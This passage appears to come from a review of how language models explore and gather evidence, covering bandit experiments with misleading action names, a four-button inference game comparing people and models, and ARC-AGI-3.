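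In one condition, the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In another, they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and either matched the rewards or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0, if the model always took the best action, to 1, if it always took the worst.

| Model | Random names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
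| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

UCB1, which never sees the names, scored 0.15. When the prompt described a shop recommending clothes, OLMo scored 1.00 with swapped names, meaning it recommended the worst item every time. Most of the misleading names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing task when the names drew on general knowledge about what customers would like. Each figure averages only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

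Names usually carry information that a Bayesian agent should use, so Austin and colleagues are too strict in treating any influence of names as a departure from good decision-making. The models' mistake was relying on the names without testing them. Suppose the "Highest" action has given a reward of 25 and 20 rounds remain. The agent expects "Lowest" to give 25 less if the names are correct and 50 more if they are wrong. Trying "Lowest" once loses 25 if the names are correct. If they are wrong, the agent can keep choosing it and gain 1,000 over the 20 rounds. A far-sighted agent should therefore try "Lowest" unless it is more than 97.6% sure that the names are correct.

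As with the dogmatic prior, an agent that never tries "Lowest" gets no evidence against its belief. Warning the models that names might mislead them made them explore only slightly more in most cases. Telling them directly to explore had a much larger effect, but it replaces the model's judgement with the experimenter's. Both instructions usually increased regret when the names were correct.

The models also explored more when rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves the problem unchanged for an agent that knows the scale, but Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a first result below zero than after one above zero. For Gemini, the effect appeared only in the clothing task with names that drew on general knowledge.

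Krueger and her co-authors' results suggest one explanation for the extra switching. A model that expects positive rewards will try something else after a negative one, even if it is greedy. Austin's team did not compare games with few and many rounds left, so the switching may have nothing to do with the value of learning.

### Gathering evidence and using it

An agent can make a wrong choice because it collected poor evidence or because it misread good evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates these causes. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time, and the other three turn red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds. The player then names the biased button, and only this final answer counts.

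The best strategy is to press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. If A turns red on the first press, the probability that it is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%. With one press left, pressing A again raises the expected chance of a correct answer to 44.2%. Pressing B leaves that chance at 37.5%, because neither result would give the player a better answer than A, so the press has no value, as Good's theorem implies.

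Guiomar and colleagues tested people and many language models. A player's sampling loss is how much their choice of buttons lowers the chance of success, assuming they then draw the best conclusion. Their inference loss is the further drop caused by the conclusion they actually draw. The optimal player succeeds 67.8% of the time.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 46 people | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
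| Eight models with extended reasoning (average) | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. People were better at choosing which buttons to press, and every model had a higher sampling loss than they did. The reasoning models were better at drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning cut the eight models' inference loss by 10.9 points on average but their sampling loss by only 3.0. The amount of thinking alone can't explain this difference, since gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote more text when choosing buttons than when giving its final answer.

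Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. It failed to use its beliefs when choosing what to test, which is a different fault from greedy play. In this game, an agent that spreads its presses evenly learns less of what it needs, even though it might seem to be exploring more.

The team also examined gpt-oss-20b's internal activity during one game in which the evidence first favoured button C and later A. With high reasoning effort, the activity moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A. With low effort, it stayed close to the pattern for C. This suggests that reasoning helped the model give up an early hypothesis, but the evidence comes from a single game, and the team did not alter the activity to see whether the choice changed.

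Because pressing a button earns no reward, the game shows whether a player can choose a useful test but not whether it would give up reward to run one. The best test is to press the button that is the player's current best guess, so a player can do well without planning by always pressing that button. Rounds in which that button is unavailable are more revealing, and people outperformed the models most in those rounds.

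### Games without instructions

Real tasks seldom come with a list of actions and a summary of past results. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of games that players have to work out by playing them. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. Newer models have scored far higher.

This rapid improvement is a reason not to apply the bandit results to current systems. Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. The results describe ways exploration can fail, and each would have to be checked again in a new model. *UltraHorizon* (2025) reports another such failure. It gave models long exploration tasks, such as working out the rules of an imaginary genetics laboratory, and some models submitted their answers too early when they could decide when to stop.

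A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can get the information it needs by acting, but not how it does so. The model might deliberately choose moves that would distinguish between two possible rules, or it might follow its best guess and learn from the surprises. It might also have a better prior about how games work, and so need fewer tests. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could pause a game when two rules fit everything so far, then offer one move that scores points under both rules and another that would reveal which is true. If the model chose the revealing move more often when it had more moves left, it would be giving weight to what it could learn.
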